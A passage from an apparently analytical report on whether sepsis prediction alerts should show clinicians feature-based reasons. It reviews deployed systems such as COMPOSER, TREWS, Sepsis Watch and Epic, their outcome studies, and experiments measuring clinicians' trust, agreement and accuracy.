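A risk score that reflects what the treating doctor already suspects can still help someone who doesn't know of that suspicion, such as a nurse in a remote monitoring centre or a doctor taking over at night. The list should distinguish "lactate 4.1" from "lactate ordered at 14:00" for these readers, because only the first is a finding about the patient.

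Even an alert that precedes the formal onset of sepsis may come after clinicians have decided to treat it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert four hours before the patient met that definition would have reached them three hours after they had decided to treat. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

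### The same list for true and false alerts

Two days after an operation, a woman has a temperature of 38.4°C, a heart rate of 115 and a high white cell count. She may have an infected wound, or her body may be reacting normally to the surgery. Pancreatitis, major injuries and some drug reactions can cause the same three abnormalities. Lactate is no more specific. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) note in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* that lactate levels also depend on stress hormones and how fast the liver clears lactate, so a high level does not prove that tissues lack oxygen.

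False alerts will tend to have convincing lists. The model raises a false alert when a patient without sepsis has measurements like those of patients with sepsis, and the list shows the measurements that were most similar.

The worked example at the start of the report had 160 true and 686 false alerts. Suppose heart rate, temperature and white cell count headed the list in 70% of the true alerts and 60% of the false ones. That list would then accompany 112 true and 412 false alerts, so an alert with it would have a 21% chance of being true, compared with 19% for all alerts.

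For an ideal model, the list would not change the chance at all. The software calculates both the score and the list from the patient's record, x. If the score already equals the true probability of sepsis given that record, then

P(sepsis | score, list) = score

because the list contains nothing that the score has not already taken into account. Real models fall short of this ideal, so alerts with some lists may be more reliable than others. Developers could check by counting how often alerts with each top feature turn out to be true, and staff would learn more from that figure than from the feature's name.

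The list can still help someone who knows something that isn't in the record. If heart rate tops the list and the nurse knows the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, the nurse has good reason to doubt the alert.

### The argument against explaining single alerts

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of this kind give false reassurance about individual decisions. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and fall back on intuition. A doctor who sees "breathing rate, temperature, lactate" may think these are signs of sepsis and trust the alert more, but a false alert could easily have come with the same list.

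Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. For decisions about patients, they want trust to rest on validation, meaning thorough testing of the model's performance. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

Babic and colleagues call the false impression that a post hoc explanation has made a model clearer "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* reports Ghassemi's concern that doctors may "over-trust" a more transparent tool and make more errors.

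Validation can show that 19% of alerts are true, but not whether the alert on the screen is one of them. People who defend feature lists hope the lists can provide that missing information, and they offer three main arguments.

The most convincing argument for a feature list is that it can expose wrong data. Cinà and colleagues contrast medical records with images. If software highlights the area around a kidney on a scan, a doctor can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. "Temperature 41.5°C" has a clear meaning, and a nurse can measure it again. With 65 features behind the score, it helps to know which three or four to check first. But staff see the list only when an alert appears, so it can't reveal an error that prevents the alert, as might happen if someone records a heart rate of 130 as 70.

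A list may also direct attention to a measurement that staff have missed. This is plausible for a platelet count that arrived an hour ago and nobody has opened, but much less so for a fast breathing rate already flashing on the bedside monitor. The list can also draw attention away from signs that the model doesn't receive. A nurse who goes straight to the breathing rate may overlook a spreading rash. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that people more readily believe explanations that confirm what they already think, and they recommend training. They compare the problem to the misuse of p-values in research, which they don't consider a good reason to abandon significance tests. The comparison is not very encouraging, since researchers still misuse p-values after decades of teaching. Experiments are needed to find out whether lists help clinicians reject wrong alerts.

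Accountability is a weaker argument for saving the lists. After a patient comes to harm, a saved list would show investigators what the staff saw. But investigators need the input values and the exact model version to reconstruct the score, and with those they can calculate a new list by any method. A saved list could also lead them to blame the wrong person, because a doctor who dismissed an alert that listed plausible reasons may look careless in hindsight, even if most alerts listing those reasons were false.

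Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital need not choose between validation and explanation, and that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. The Epic results show how the two could work together. Validation showed that the model's predictions were no better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis, and a list dominated by antibiotic orders could have suggested why. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use of explanations, so the disagreement is about showing a list to staff with each alert. The best reason to show it is to let staff check the data, but that does not justify presenting the list as evidence that the patient has sepsis.

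### Counterfactual statements

A counterfactual statement shows staff what would have changed the model's output, for example, "With a breathing rate below 25 instead of 32, there would have been no alert." The software finds the threshold of 25 by rerunning the model with changed values, as in the previous section's lactate example.

The statement gives only one of many possible answers. A lower temperature, or smaller changes in both temperature and breathing rate, might have prevented the same alert. Some answers make no medical sense, such as the severe hypothermia that "corrected" one patient's prediction in Lemaire and colleagues' model. Clinicians could easily mistake the sensible ones for treatment goals, which is the paracetamol problem again.

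The wording can reduce this risk by referring to the measurement instead of the patient: "If the reading of 32 is wrong and the true rate is below 25, ignore this alert and wait for the next score." A nurse can check the reading by counting the patient's breaths.

### Uncertainty ranges and test suggestions in SepsisLab

A single risk score and its feature list don't show how uncertain the score is. Two patients can have the same score and the same list, but one may have a full set of recent blood results, while the software may have filled in several of the other's missing results with averages. The second patient's score could change a lot when the real results arrive.

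Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed a prototype called SepsisLab, described in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023). They divide diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. An ordinary sepsis alert supports only the last step, while SepsisLab is meant to help earlier, mainly with gathering data. It shows the patient's current risk and the projected risk over the next four hours, each with an uncertainty range. It also ranks the five missing laboratory tests that matter most and lets the doctor preview how a result would change the prediction.

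A simplified calculation shows how software can rank tests that nobody has done. Suppose a patient has a risk score of 0.36 and is missing two results. From similar patients, the software estimates how likely each result is, and it runs the model for each possibility:

| Missing test | Possible result | Chance | Risk score with that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Normal | 60% | 0.20 |
| Lactate | High | 40% | 0.60 |
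| Platelets | Normal | 90% | 0.34 |
| Platelets | Low | 10% | 0.54 |

The possible scores average 0.36 for both tests, but their standard deviation is 0.20 for lactate and 0.06 for platelets. Lactate ranks first because its result would reduce the uncertainty more. If the software had filled in both missing values with the reference average, a feature list would have given both tests an attribution of zero.

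The lactate result could also change what the doctor does. Suppose the doctor would treat at any score above 0.30. A normal lactate would bring the score below that level and a high one would keep it above, whereas the doctor would treat after either platelet result. Software that ranks tests only by how much they reduce uncertainty might recommend a test that could move the score from 0.70 to either 0.55 or 0.95, although the doctor would treat in both cases.

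The estimated chances are a weak point because doctors often order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient. Software that learns from those patients how common a high lactate is will probably overestimate the chance for a patient whose doctor saw no need for the test. An uncertainty range based on missing results also leaves out other sources of error, so it could be very narrow even for a model that has mostly learned to base its scores on what doctors order.

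Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also use DeepAISE's feature list to schedule new laboratory tests for the top features, so that the model always has recent values. This would update results that already influence the score, while SepsisLab looks for missing tests.

Both approaches could change what the data mean. Once software prompts a lactate order, the order is no longer a sign of a doctor's worry, but a model trained on the old records may still raise the score because of it. The higher score could then prompt more tests, and this cycle could continue until the developers retrain the model or remove orders from its inputs.

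## Sepsis alerts with reasons in hospital use

Hospitals have used several sepsis systems while researchers still disagree about whether staff should see a feature list with each alert. Some but not all of these systems show reasons, and only two of the six in the table are known to be deep networks.

| System | Model | What staff see | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER (UC San Diego) | Deep network | Alert with the risk score and top features | Emergency nurses; doctors see the result on a patient board |
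| Sepsis Watch (Duke) | Deep network | One of three coloured risk levels, without reasons | Rapid response nurses, who contact the doctor |
| TREWS (Johns Hopkins) | Not deep; reportedly a random forest | The model's measurements, with stars beside the most important | Doctors and nurses |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Not deep; logistic regression | An alert in the patient's record | Varies by hospital |
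| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Machine learning on 22 inputs, not described as deep | One of four risk levels; researchers have tested a screen that adds SHAP values | Doctors and nurses |
| Early Warning System 2.0 (University of Pennsylvania) | Not deep; random forest | Recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital signs | Nurses, doctors and a rapid response coordinator |

### COMPOSER's alert at UC San Diego

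COMPOSER, the successor to DeepAISE, began running in two UC San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a feed-forward network, which does not itself carry information from one hour to the next. Every hour, COMPOSER estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours.

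When COMPOSER's score crosses the threshold, the software writes the score and the top features into the patient's record, and an alert listing those features appears when a nurse next opens the chart. The developers chose to alert nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and may miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. Doctors see the results on the department's patient board instead. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, say the team included the score and the top features "to increase transparency".

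The nurse can choose one of three responses:

- "No infection suspected" silences the alert for 8 hours.
- "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" silences it for 12 hours.
- "Will notify MD immediately" also silences it for 12 hours, and lets the nurse message the doctor from the same window.

Over half of nurses' responses were "will notify MD immediately". They left the chart without choosing a response in only 5.9% of cases. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, so alert fatigue was probably a smaller problem than with systems that interrupt staff every shift.

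These responses do not show whether the listed reasons affected what nurses did. A nurse may have contacted the doctor because of the feature list, the score, the patient's appearance or the alert itself, and the software recorded the same click in each case.

### The before-and-after study

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They fitted a statistical model to the earlier monthly results, taking account of season, patient numbers, age, other illnesses, COVID-19 and severity. They used the model to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER.

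| Outcome | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Full sepsis bundle completed | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% | Yes |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% | Yes |
| Fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% | Yes |
| Transfer to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% | No |

The sepsis bundle includes lactate tests, blood cultures before antibiotics, antibiotics within three hours and, for some patients, a large volume of fluid. Completion of the bundle rose at both hospitals. Mortality fell significantly at the "safety net" hospital, which serves many patients with little access to care elsewhere, but did not change significantly at the other, a specialist referral centre.

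The main result is a 1.9-percentage-point reduction in mortality, or about 22 lives saved over five months. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, and a difference that small between groups of this size could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points come from the model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. That forecast is plausible because the months after the launch were mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes are worse, but five months is a short time to test it.

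The effect is also surprisingly large for the number of alerts. COMPOSER produced about 1,120 alerts during the study. In earlier data, 20.1% of its alerts were true, and at that rate the study would have had about 225 true alerts among 1,152 patients with sepsis. If the alerts saved 22 lives among those 225 patients, they cut mortality in that group by almost ten percentage points. That seems too large a drop to come from somewhat earlier antibiotics and fluids. More of the alerts may have been true in live use, or the launch may have helped patients who never triggered one. Boussina and colleagues speculate that the launch made staff more aware of sepsis.

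The launch involved much more than a new screen, and any of the other work could have improved care. The team spent about six months preparing, surveyed nurses, held training sessions and revised the alert in response to their comments. Physicians reviewed the model's output in a silent trial, and the developers adjusted the algorithm as a result. Nurses continued to receive feedback after the launch.

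The definition of sepsis also makes the mortality figures harder to interpret, because it required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction. An alert that prompts more cultures and antibiotics can therefore add milder cases to the group and lower its death rate without saving anyone. The number of patients who counted as septic rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If all the extra patients were mild cases who survived, that alone would have lowered mortality from 10.3% to 9.3%. However, the median SOFA score and lactate level were the same before and after the launch, which is evidence against a shift toward milder cases, and more infections in winter could explain the increase in patients.

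Boussina and colleagues see a likely mechanism in the nurses' responses, but those responses probably reflected how obviously ill the patients were, and obviously ill patients get antibiotics sooner with or without an alert. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, patients whose nurse chose "will notify MD immediately" received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than patients whose nurse gave no response. The difference was almost as large, 19 hours, when the nurse chose "sepsis treatment/workup in progress", even though staff had already acted and the alert had little to add.

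The study also left out patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis. These are the patients who would be harmed if a persuasive list of reasons led to unnecessary antibiotics.

### What staff thought of COMPOSER

Ramesh and colleagues surveyed staff caring for a patient with a COMPOSER alert. About half of those contacted replied, giving 114 responses, including 76 from doctors and 34 from nurses. Of these, 38% found the alert useful, 39% were neutral and 23% found it not useful.

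Among doctors with up to five years of experience, 14% said the alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with none of the more experienced doctors. Junior doctors may have more to learn from an alert, or they may be more willing to follow one. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it did not measure whether the changes were right for the patient. Its question also covered the alert as a whole, so the answers don't show whether the junior doctors were responding to the reasons.

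### The language-model extension

By May 2024, the San Diego team had added a language model that reads clinical notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, call the result COMPOSER-LLM. It works in stages:

1. COMPOSER calculates its usual risk score. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately, and a score below 0.5 triggers none.
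2. For scores in between, the language model searches the notes for signs such as confusion, low urine output or a cough. For each sign it answers yes or no, with a short justification. The software asks three times and takes the majority answer.
3. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank 19 conditions by likelihood. They include severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the lung.
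4. The software triggers an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

A ranked list of conditions gives staff a different kind of reason, because it names possible causes of a sign such as fast breathing. For 73.2% of the false alerts in the live test, the patient's actual diagnosis was among the system's top five conditions. A nurse could also check a justification against the note it came from. But the justification only explains why the language model marked a sign as present, not why the neural network gave the patient a score of 0.62.

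The team tested COMPOSER-LLM on live data from 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. Its language model, Mixtral 8x7B, is weak by current standards.

| Measure | COMPOSER alone | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alerts per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.86 |

The way the team counted alerts makes the improvement look larger than staff would notice on a ward. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as true if severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient without sepsis, the alert would still interrupt a nurse but would not lower the positive predictive value.

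Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of the false alerts may therefore have been useful, although outside reviewers would have made this more convincing. The system ran without showing alerts to staff, so the test did not measure its effect on care or how staff would use its explanations.

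### TREWS and the starred measurements

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, as a random forest, so it is probably not a deep network. Its screen shows the starred list of measurements and prompts doctors to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they know more.

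Doctors and nurses used TREWS far more than most alert systems. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, by Henry and colleagues, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This rate is not quite the same as a positive predictive value, because clinicians made their judgments after seeing the alerts, and a convincing display could raise the rate without making the model more accurate. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, who develop a competing system, cite a positive predictive value of 16.7% for TREWS in patients who were not already on antibiotics.

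The main outcome study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis. According to Azamfirei and colleagues' summary, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. They may have been quicker when the signs were clear or the ward was calm, and either could also have improved the patient's chances of survival. Every doctor had access to the same starred list, so the comparison cannot show what effect the stars had.

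Henry and colleagues' interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals suggest that the stars contributed little. Clinicians had limited time to look at feature importance, and they did not think understanding the system's logic for one patient would change their decisions. Some believed TREWS checked each measurement against a fixed threshold, like the simpler alert it had replaced. Starring a few measurements on a screen could easily give that impression.

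They trusted the system mainly because they had watched it work on their own patients, heard colleagues recommend it and read about its validation. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled those at the hospital. The developers had also delayed alerts until a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that doctors had something to verify at the bedside. The delay made alerts easier to believe but gave doctors less advance warning.

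Several clinicians worried that colleagues would follow the tool instead of assessing the patient, a tendency called automation bias. The interviews do not show how often this happened. They also come from one hospital where adoption was unusually high, and clinicians who dislike an alert system might care more about its reasons.

### Sepsis Watch without individual reasons

The team behind Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital that updates its risk scores every hour, chose not to explain individual scores. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2019) argue that interpretability has limits as a way to ensure accuracy and accountability, and that hospitals can pursue these goals by other means. Duke relied mainly on validation and a carefully designed workflow.

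Rapid response nurses monitor the patients on a separate screen and contact the emergency doctor when they are concerned. The doctor therefore hears from someone who has already looked at the patient's data, can answer questions, and can mention a recent operation or a note from the family that the model never received. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, which reports interviews with these nurses and doctors, the designers replaced the numerical score with three coloured risk levels to reduce mental effort.

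The doctor then hears the nurse's own reasons. These may differ from the features behind the model's score, so they don't faithfully explain it, but they are about the patient, which is usually what the doctor wants to know about.

Riahi, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* that Sepsis Watch classed an average of seven patients a day as high-risk during a six-month pilot. They say compliance with the sepsis bundle improved, although the percentages they give date from before the launch. In a later test on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, the AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, which is good evidence that the model can rank patients at other hospitals. Boussina and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet published survival results for Sepsis Watch, so we can't use it to judge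 whether a system without reasons saves as many lives as one with them.

### Epic's alert

The Epic Sepsis Model is readable but has not gained much trust. Azamfirei and colleagues cite an external test on 38,455 hospital stays in which it had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Workload partly explains the low rate, and many alerts may have been redundant because the model relies on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

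Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomised project at one centre that had better results. Patients whose care included the Epic score spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days. Researchers have not repeated this result elsewhere.

COMPOSER's developers, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, compared it with Epic's sepsis alert at one hospital before COMPOSER went into use. In intensive care, Epic's alert produced 0.132 false alarms per patient-hour and COMPOSER produced 0.029. In the emergency department, the rates were almost equal at 0.050 and 0.047, and Epic's positive predictive value was higher, at 35.9% against 20.8%. COMPOSER's alerts there came earlier, a median of 1.0 hour before clinicians suspected infection, compared with 0.1 hours for Epic's. An extra hour is useful, but a nurse who reads COMPOSER's reasons will often be looking at a patient in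 whom the doctor would soon suspect infection anyway.

These studies measured accuracy and outcomes. None of them tested whether staff act differently when they can see which features raised an Epic score.

### The Sepsis ImmunoScore and FDA review

The Sepsis ImmunoScore combines 22 vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. It was the first AI-based sepsis software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024). It places each patient in one of four risk categories, for which its developers published likelihood ratios of 0.1 (low), 0.5 (medium), 2.1 (high) and 8.3 (very high).

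Doctors can use a likelihood ratio, which a feature list doesn't provide, to calculate how far to revise an earlier estimate. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, which means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A "very high" result multiplies the odds by 8.3 and raises the chance to 67%. A "low" result reduces it to about 2%. The calculation assumes that the doctor didn't already base the first estimate on the same vital signs and blood results. Otherwise, it counts that evidence twice.

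In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), Watson, Staples and colleagues showed 30 clinicians the ImmunoScore screen for real past patients, with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the screen with the values, and they said in every assessment that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result.

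This is strong evidence that clinicians like such lists and can read them. The study did not measure whether the lists improved clinicians' decisions, and a misleading explanation might have received equally good ratings. The Johns Hopkins interviews also suggest that clinicians on a busy ward often lack time to study a screen, unlike those in a structured assessment.

US law gives developers an incentive to show reasons. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA asked developers to describe the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and to point out missing or unusual data for the individual patient.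 A list of top features would cover only a small part of this. The same guidance treated software that raises alerts for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as a device even if it shows reasons, partly because staff may have no time to review the basis of an urgent alert. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, and in May it cleared a continuous AI sepsis monitor for the first time, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). Bayesian Health is the company of Suchi Saria, one of the developers of TREWS. The article adds that many earlier sepsis tools had operated as general decision support without FDA review.

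News reports of the clearance, such as HealthDay's *FDA approves AI sepsis tool that detects infection hours earlier than doctors* (2026), repeated Johns Hopkins' figure of nearly 20% fewer deaths. That is close to the 18.7% in the outcome study, which compared alerts that clinicians confirmed quickly with the rest. If the university's figure comes from that study, it has the same weakness.

### A survey of 362 live alerts

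The most detailed survey of reactions to individual alerts comes from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) questioned staff within six hours of each of 362 alerts from Early Warning System 2.0. Answers came from 180 nurses and 107 "providers" (doctors and other clinicians who can prescribe).

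| Answer | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| The alert changed the patient's management | 30% | 9% |
| The alert was helpful | 42% | 16% |
| They found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Their view of the patient's sepsis risk did not change | 55% | 62% |

In *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) describe alerts that contained a notice that the system had fired, relevant recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital-sign trends. The alerts did not show which of the random forest's 587 features had raised the patient's score, though the team published a general ranking of the most important features.

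The survey is therefore weak evidence against attributions, but it points to a problem they would share. An earlier summary of the same project, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, reports that staff who found alerts unhelpful complained of irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about. A list that correctly names a fast heart rate as the main contributor would draw the same complaint from a nurse who has been watching that heart rate all day. Staff who found the alerts helpful mentioned better communication within the team and closer monitoring, neither of which depends on the alert giving reasons.

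Nurses may have reported more benefit than providers because an alert gives them grounds to call a doctor. Only 30% of providers completed the survey, so the less satisfied ones may not have replied.

The effect on patients was small. Giannini and colleagues compared eight months of alerts with about six months when the system ran without alerting staff. With alerts, staff ordered more lactate tests and gave more fluids, and patients who needed intensive care reached it sooner. The median time to antibiotics was 9 hours 47 minutes with alerts and 11 hours 12 minutes without, but the difference was not significant. Mortality did not change significantly either.

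### Separating the reasons from the alert

Hospitals cannot determine from these studies whether to show reasons with sepsis alerts. In San Diego, the feature list was introduced at the same time as the alert, the message window and the training. Researchers at Johns Hopkins compared fast and slow responses to the same screen. The Pennsylvania team compared showing alerts with not showing them. Watson and colleagues varied only the reasons, but they did so outside patient care.

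Comparing results between hospitals would not show whether displaying reasons helps. COMPOSER shows its top features and Sepsis Watch doesn't, but they also differ in their models, patients, staff and the person who receives the alert. Systems can also have good results without any evidence that reasons contributed. England's Digital Sepsis Alert, used in northwest London hospitals, identifies patients from real-time record data. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by the system, who were also 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The summary credits prompt assessment and well-designed workflow, and does not mention a display of reasons.

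A trial that randomises the whole alert cannot isolate the effect of showing reasons, because it measures the combined effect of the prediction, the interruption and whatever the screen shows. Boussina and colleagues describe one such trial, of 142 patients, in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and length of stay.

A trial of the reasons would use the same model, threshold and recipients throughout and vary only the display:

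- One group of staff would see the risk score alone.
- Another would see the score with the patient's most abnormal recent measurements, chosen without using the model.
- A third would see the score with the model's own feature list.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether extra patient data help, and comparing the second with the third would show whether attributions add anything to a simple list of abnormal results. Without the second group, a benefit from having the latest lactate on the screen could be mistaken for a benefit from explaining the model.

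Randomising whole departments would be better than randomising individual patients, because a nurse who saw reasons for one patient might look for the same signs in the next. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a stepped-wedge trial of this kind, in which wards start without an alert and adopt it in random order until all have it. Because a display is easy to switch back, departments could instead alternate between versions every few months, in random order, so that each serves as its own comparison.

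Researchers would have to follow every patient with an alert, including those who turned out not to have sepsis. They could not rely on the usual Sepsis-3 label to tell true alerts from false ones, because the label depends on cultures and antibiotics that the display might prompt staff to order. Instead, reviewers would have to judge each case without knowing which version the staff had seen.

Mortality would be an impractical main outcome for a trial comparing two displays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, the trial would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis. San Diego's two departments produce 235 alerts a month, so if one in five is true, they would take 48 years to reach that number. Detecting a rise in timely treatment from 55% to 60% would need about 3,060 true alerts, which would take them more than five years. Randomising departments instead of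 patients would increase these numbers, so many hospitals would have to take part.

A trial could get an answer much sooner by measuring how staff respond to false alerts. If staff started antibiotics after 25% of false alerts when they saw only the score, and after 30% when they also saw reasons, a trial would need about 2,500 false alerts to detect the difference. The San Diego departments would have that many in 13 months.

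## Experiments and interviews with clinicians

Researchers can test whether explanations improve decisions by showing clinicians the same patients and advice, with or without an explanation, and comparing what they decide. Most such experiments use written cases instead of live alerts. They also define success differently, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

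Researchers use four main measures:

- stated trust, which is how reliable or useful clinicians say the system is
- agreement, which is how often their decisions match the model's output
- accuracy, which is how often their final decisions are right
- rejection of wrong advice, which is how often they decide correctly when the model is wrong.

Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose staff receive 100 sepsis alerts, 19 of them true, as in the earlier example. The invented figures below compare staff who see only the score with staff who also see the reasons for it.

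| | Score alone | Score with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on (of 19) | 15 | 17 |
| False alerts acted on (of 81) | 20 | 35 |
| Agreement with the alerts | 35% | 52% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 63% |
| False alerts rejected | 75% | 57% |

When shown the reasons, staff followed the alerts more often but made 13 more mistakes per 100 alerts. A researcher who measured only agreement would call the reasons a success. Staff might well report more trust too, given their higher agreement.

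Accuracy is also an imperfect measure because it gives all mistakes equal weight. When alerts included reasons, staff acted on two more true alerts and 15 more false ones. A hospital might accept 15 unnecessary bedside checks to reach two more patients with sepsis, but probably not 15 unnecessary courses of antibiotics. Studies should therefore report responses to true and false alerts separately.

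### Prescribing with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The AI recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on past records to find the doses that lead to the best outcomes.

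Each doctor worked through 16 cases under four conditions. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the model's suggested doses, or the model's suggestion with a simple display of feature importance.

The model's suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with the cases without advice, and by 85 mL an hour when an explanation was added. The vasopressor dose changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The advice clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect.

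Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Ratings were low, averaging about 2 out of 5, and several doctors said that the listed features made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion.

Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the researchers could measure how much the suggestions influenced doctors but not whether the doctors' doses became more accurate. An explanation could have improved decisions by making doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less, without changing the average shift in dose.

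The same team looked for signs of this in a simulated intensive-care room. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They examined a mannequin, chose doses, and then saw an invented AI recommendation, either safe or unsafe, with four explanations beside it, including feature importance. The doctors could then change their doses.

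Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704, but almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. If doctors use explanations to catch bad advice, they should study the explanations more closely in unsafe cases too. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

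Ratings again predicted behaviour poorly. The doctors rated one explanation, a set of examples from the training data, as much less useful than explanations in general. Yet relative to its size on the screen, it attracted the most attention, and feature importance attracted the least. This doesn't show that the examples were useful, since the doctors may have looked at them longer because they found them confusing.

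The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe suggestions by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe ones by 0.04, so they did not simply accept dangerous suggestions. The unsafe suggestions were probably further from what they would have prescribed anyway, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of the explanations. Advice still influences doctors considerably in such simulations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

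### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

The size of a dose change doesn't show why a doctor made it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients on a screen. They used a retrained version of the AI Clinician and chose cases where its advice differed from what doctors usually did.

Every clinician treated the first patient without advice and the second with a one-line recommendation. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five most important features. For the fourth, a ranking of alternative treatments replaced the chart.

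Adding the SHAP chart to the AI's recommendation raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and of how much it helped their confidence by 1.08 points. But the chart hardly changed their decisions. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without the chart, compared with 33% when they had no advice.

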